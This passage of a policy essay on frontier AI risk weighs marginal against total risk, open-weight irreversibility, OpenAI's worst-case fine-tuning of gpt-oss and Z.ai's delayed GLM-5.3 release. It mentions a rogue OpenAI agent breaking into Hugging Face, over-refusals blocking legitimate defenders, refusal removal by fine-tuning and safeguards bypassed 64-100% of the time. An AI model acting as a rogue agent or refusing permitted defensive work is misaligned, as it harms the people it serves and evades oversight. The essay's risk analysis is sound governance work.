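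But once all three companies are at work, each can make the same calculation about itself. Their marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, which leaves out more than 80 points of the total. Even the 2.88 points from one company is an enormous amount to add to the chance that everyone dies. If all three stopped together, the risk from them would fall to zero. The example therefore supports both the claim that one company can do little alone and the critics' claim that marginal risk is the wrong measure for a decision the companies could make together.

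The small figure for the third developer depends on assuming that the risk is already very high and that the first success determines the outcome. When each model has a small, independent chance of causing disaster, as in the 1% example, each new one adds nearly that full chance to the total risk. A new model adds less if all the models share a hidden flaw because their developers use similar methods, but another competitor might also increase the risk by making everyone hurry.

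Anthropic's policy rests on a version of the reply. The company argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning is weak because rivals can use it too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

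Anthropic tries to limit the problem with promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own models until it can. It makes a similar promise to wait if it is clearly in the lead. These promises don't apply when a careless rival is close behind, but the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected the idea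 that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argued that developers can change the size of the risk. If so, a company can't treat its rivals' risk as entirely beyond its influence.

### A fixed baseline or a ceiling on total risk

Part of this dispute is about facts that researchers could check. Developers could test each new model against both a fixed baseline and the latest models, and publish both results. If the risk above a 2023 baseline stayed flat over several generations of models because defenders kept up, the objection would be much weaker. A steady rise would support the objection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected while developers use different and shifting baselines.

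As a modest start, Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline for one threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is based on what a well-resourced team could do with a model that it could not do with only the best AI of 2023.

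One test at release won't be enough for open-weight models, because later fine-tuning can weaken their protections. Tse and colleagues want developers to set explicit triggers for further evaluation.

Measurements alone can't determine how much total risk is acceptable, so someone would have to set a ceiling. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to its expected harm. A budget for the whole industry would be much harder to set up, because it would require estimating total risk, which the marginal method was meant to avoid. Somebody would also have to divide the budget among companies. If the ceiling were 1 point and each release added 0.4, only two could go ahead, and approving them on a first-come, first-served basis would reward speed.

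Companies can't enforce such a ceiling on one another. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough information for others to compare them. This might discourage undercutting, but the standard could be too low for the models being released. Outsiders would struggle to check whether companies comply with their own limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.

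Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It expects national regulators to do this eventually, with similar rules in different countries, and sees a role for auditors and standards bodies in the meantime. A regulator could refuse a release that would push the total over the ceiling, even if that release added little risk by itself. But it would have authority only over companies in its jurisdiction, so a developer elsewhere could still publish weights that people in every country could download.

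## The objection that released weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could take Mythos 5 offline because it had kept the weights. A company that publishes its weights permanently gives up that option. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add protections or revoke access once the gpt-oss models were released.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its developer has assessed it. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Two months later it announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from further training, cyber capability grew faster than the company expected, and scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Another well-funded team could have attempted similar training on the public weights of GLM-5.2,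 though most people who download Z.ai's models have far less expertise than the company. An assessment of GLM-5.2 in June would not have measured any capability that such training added.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Critics of open release conclude that developers should demand more evidence before publishing weights than before opening an API. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. A developer can publish a model's weights today or test the model for some weeks first. If the model proves safe, waiting loses 20 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that testing would reveal a net harm of 300 units, in which case the developer would keep the weights private. In expectation, waiting prevents 10% × 300 = 30 units of harm and loses 90% × 20 = 18 units of benefit, so the developer should wait.

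If equivalent weights are already public, this release would add only 60 of harm. Waiting would then save 6 but still lose 18, so the developer should publish. The developer should also release a closed model immediately if it could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, because the release would then risk 30 instead of 300.

| Situation | Harm if the model is dangerous | Waiting saves | Waiting costs |
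|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, nothing similar public | 300 | 30 | 18 |
| Open weights, equivalent weights already public | 60 | 6 | 18 |
| Closed model, withdrawn after a tenth of the harm | 30 | 3 | 18 |

At these odds, waiting is worthwhile only if the release could add more than 180 in harm. So the fact that a release is permanent strengthens the case for caution but doesn't settle it, and a developer still needs to know what is already available.

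The benefit of waiting also depends on how likely the tests are to reveal the harm. If the chance were only 5%, waiting would save 15 and lose 19. If the developer intended to publish whatever the tests showed, the tests would save nothing, although the delay might still give other people time to prepare.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Because attackers could remove the models' refusals, testing only the finished versions would have revealed little about misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to measure the worst case by adversarially fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing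 but could not train such a model from scratch.

The OpenAI researchers compared the result with the company's closed o3 model and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It clearly beat the open models at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and roughly matched or slightly beat the best of them on the other tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

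Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way. The comparison with o3 is less useful for judging marginal risk, because people could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI controlled. The researchers therefore tested a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker might extract from it. Someone with the gpt-oss weights would not have to get past OpenAI's controls.

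Wallace and colleagues also say they gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene afterward. The fact that weights cannot be recalled can then support release, since nobody can recall DeepSeek's weights either, and an attacker denied gpt-oss would still have them. This is a good argument when the existing models are equivalent, but it exposes gpt-oss to the problem of a rising post-AI baseline.

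OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. This safeguard might have kept working after the weights were released, because attackers can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can remove a refusal. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

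METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight, and considered a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how close either model came to those thresholds.

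The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR about actors with larger budgets, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the OpenAI paper at the company's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

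Within those limits, gpt-oss was a fairly good case for judging a release by the risk it adds, because OpenAI tested a version of the model that a capable attacker might build, and similar weights were already public.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 was a harder case. When Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners would have access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. (Concordia later wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai.) The delay was a short version of the "precautionary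 friction" that the Carnegie signatories had recommended.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 did less well on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

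The company also said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. None of this binds people who download the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how they used or modified the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that after the two weeks, Z.ai released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under an MIT license, which allows almost any use.

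On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They judged that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, while also helping defenders.

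Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells the Claude models that did well in the comparison. But Irregular, a security research firm, also found the model dangerous. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). About two and a half years after Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, an open model's own developer was warning about what the model could do.

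### Equal capability is not equal availability

How much risk GLM-5.3 added depends on the baseline, and three are plausible.

| Baseline | Who could use it | How GLM-5.3 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier open models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Anyone with suitable hardware | Much more capable and equally available |
| Closed models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5 | Customers, subject to refusals and bans | Similar at finding flaws, weaker at exploiting them, much less controlled |
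| Claude Mythos Preview | Organizations that Anthropic had vetted | Broadly similar abilities, available to everyone |

Earlier open models were already fairly capable. CAISI (2026) had found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model, and GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed some help with developing attacks. CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 from its own tests, so the gap is large but approximate. Unlike gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 substantially advanced what people could do with downloadable weights.

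Attackers benefit from a capability only if they can get the model to use it for them, so test scores alone can understate the risk an open model adds. Judged by those scores, GLM-5.3 seems to add almost no risk beyond that of the best closed models, because Claude Fable 5 was better at exploiting flaws. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that a closed model can do 80% of the tasks an attacker needs and its safeguards let through only 5% of the requests. The attacker gets help with about 4% of the tasks. An open model that can do only 55% of them, but never refuses, helps with 55%. Real attackers can retry and rephrase, so the closed model's safeguards would be less effective than this, but comparing only the two models' abilities would still wrongly rank the closed model as more useful to attackers.

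Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organizations can use it. Anthropic offers these closely related models to different people because the models differ in which requests they fulfill.

Anthropic had begun restricting access in this way with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic therefore offered it through Project Glasswing, a program for trusted defenders of critical software, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

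Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier leading models, particularly in simulated attacks with many steps. If the skeptics were right, the capability was less rare than Anthropic suggested. However, GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so it did not give attackers a copy they could run unmonitored.

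### How much time a delay buys

Keeping a model closed only delays the spread of its capabilities. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

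The weights of GLM-5.3 came out a little under five months after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restrictions kept comparable abilities from the general public for roughly that long. Defenders could use the time to find flaws before attackers had similar tools, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a patch and users install it. A hospital that updates its systems once a year might gain nothing from a five-month head start.

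The lag also limits how much harm an early release can add. If a published model would cause 20 units of harm a month, and someone else will publish an equivalent in five months regardless, releasing the first model now adds about 100 units, even though its weights will remain public for decades. These numbers are invented too, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the second release will happen anyway. If the second developer is waiting to see whether the first goes ahead, the first release could cause the second.

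For a company that publishes open weights, the gap between its model and the next-best open model matters more. Z.ai's delay could keep GLM-5.3's abilities from the public only until a rival published an equally capable model. The two-week delay was also short compared with AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. It gave the partners a chance to fix the most urgent flaws, but little time for patches to reach everyone who needed them. Z.ai had also announced the approximate release date before finishing its security assessments, so it is hard to tell whether any result would have led it to withhold the weights.

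### The case for releasing anyway

Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these models too. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by a rogue OpenAI agent, after safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

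The Hugging Face case is good evidence that blanket refusals can hurt legitimate defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a closed developer could have solved the same problem by giving a vetted security team a less restricted version. Supporters of publishing weights answer that somebody then has to choose which team gets access. Z.ai objected to a few closed-model providers controlling advanced defensive tools and wanted smaller security teams and open-source developers to have them. Many of those developers maintain software that large companies depend on, and a program built around well-known organizations could easily miss them.

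*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes the related complaint that open weights let criminals run capable hacking agents privately, while many defenders could not get Mythos. Restricting a model can therefore leave defenders worse off if attackers already have a good substitute. This is an argument for giving more defenders access quickly, which a company can do without giving attackers the same access.

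A column in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems. Better security is worth having under any release policy. But the measured lag suggests that restrictions can still delay bad actors by several months, and the column's recommendation would take time to carry out.

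Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber capabilities near the state of the art. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. OpenAI would benefit commercially from limits on free competitors, and Z.ai benefits from presenting openness as a defense, so neither company's position is very persuasive without evidence.

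### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose a tiered approach, in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Developers could release the weights immediately if a model adds little risk. They could first limit a more dangerous model to vetted testers or a monitored API, then widen access as the evidence of its safety improved.

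OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits this approach reasonably well, apart from the undisclosed thresholds. Z.ai used the tiers but moved between them on a schedule. It could instead have held back the weights until, for example, the makers of widely used software had patched the serious flaws its partners found, or strong safeguards had held up against fine-tuning. If a rival published equivalent weights first, there would be less reason to keep waiting.

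A condition of the second kind might be impossible to meet with current methods, and the most capable models would then stay closed until someone else published an equivalent. Supporters of openness would object, especially if the developer alone judged whether the model had passed. A tiered scheme therefore needs someone outside the company to check the evidence, and a way for independent researchers and small security teams to get access in the meantime.
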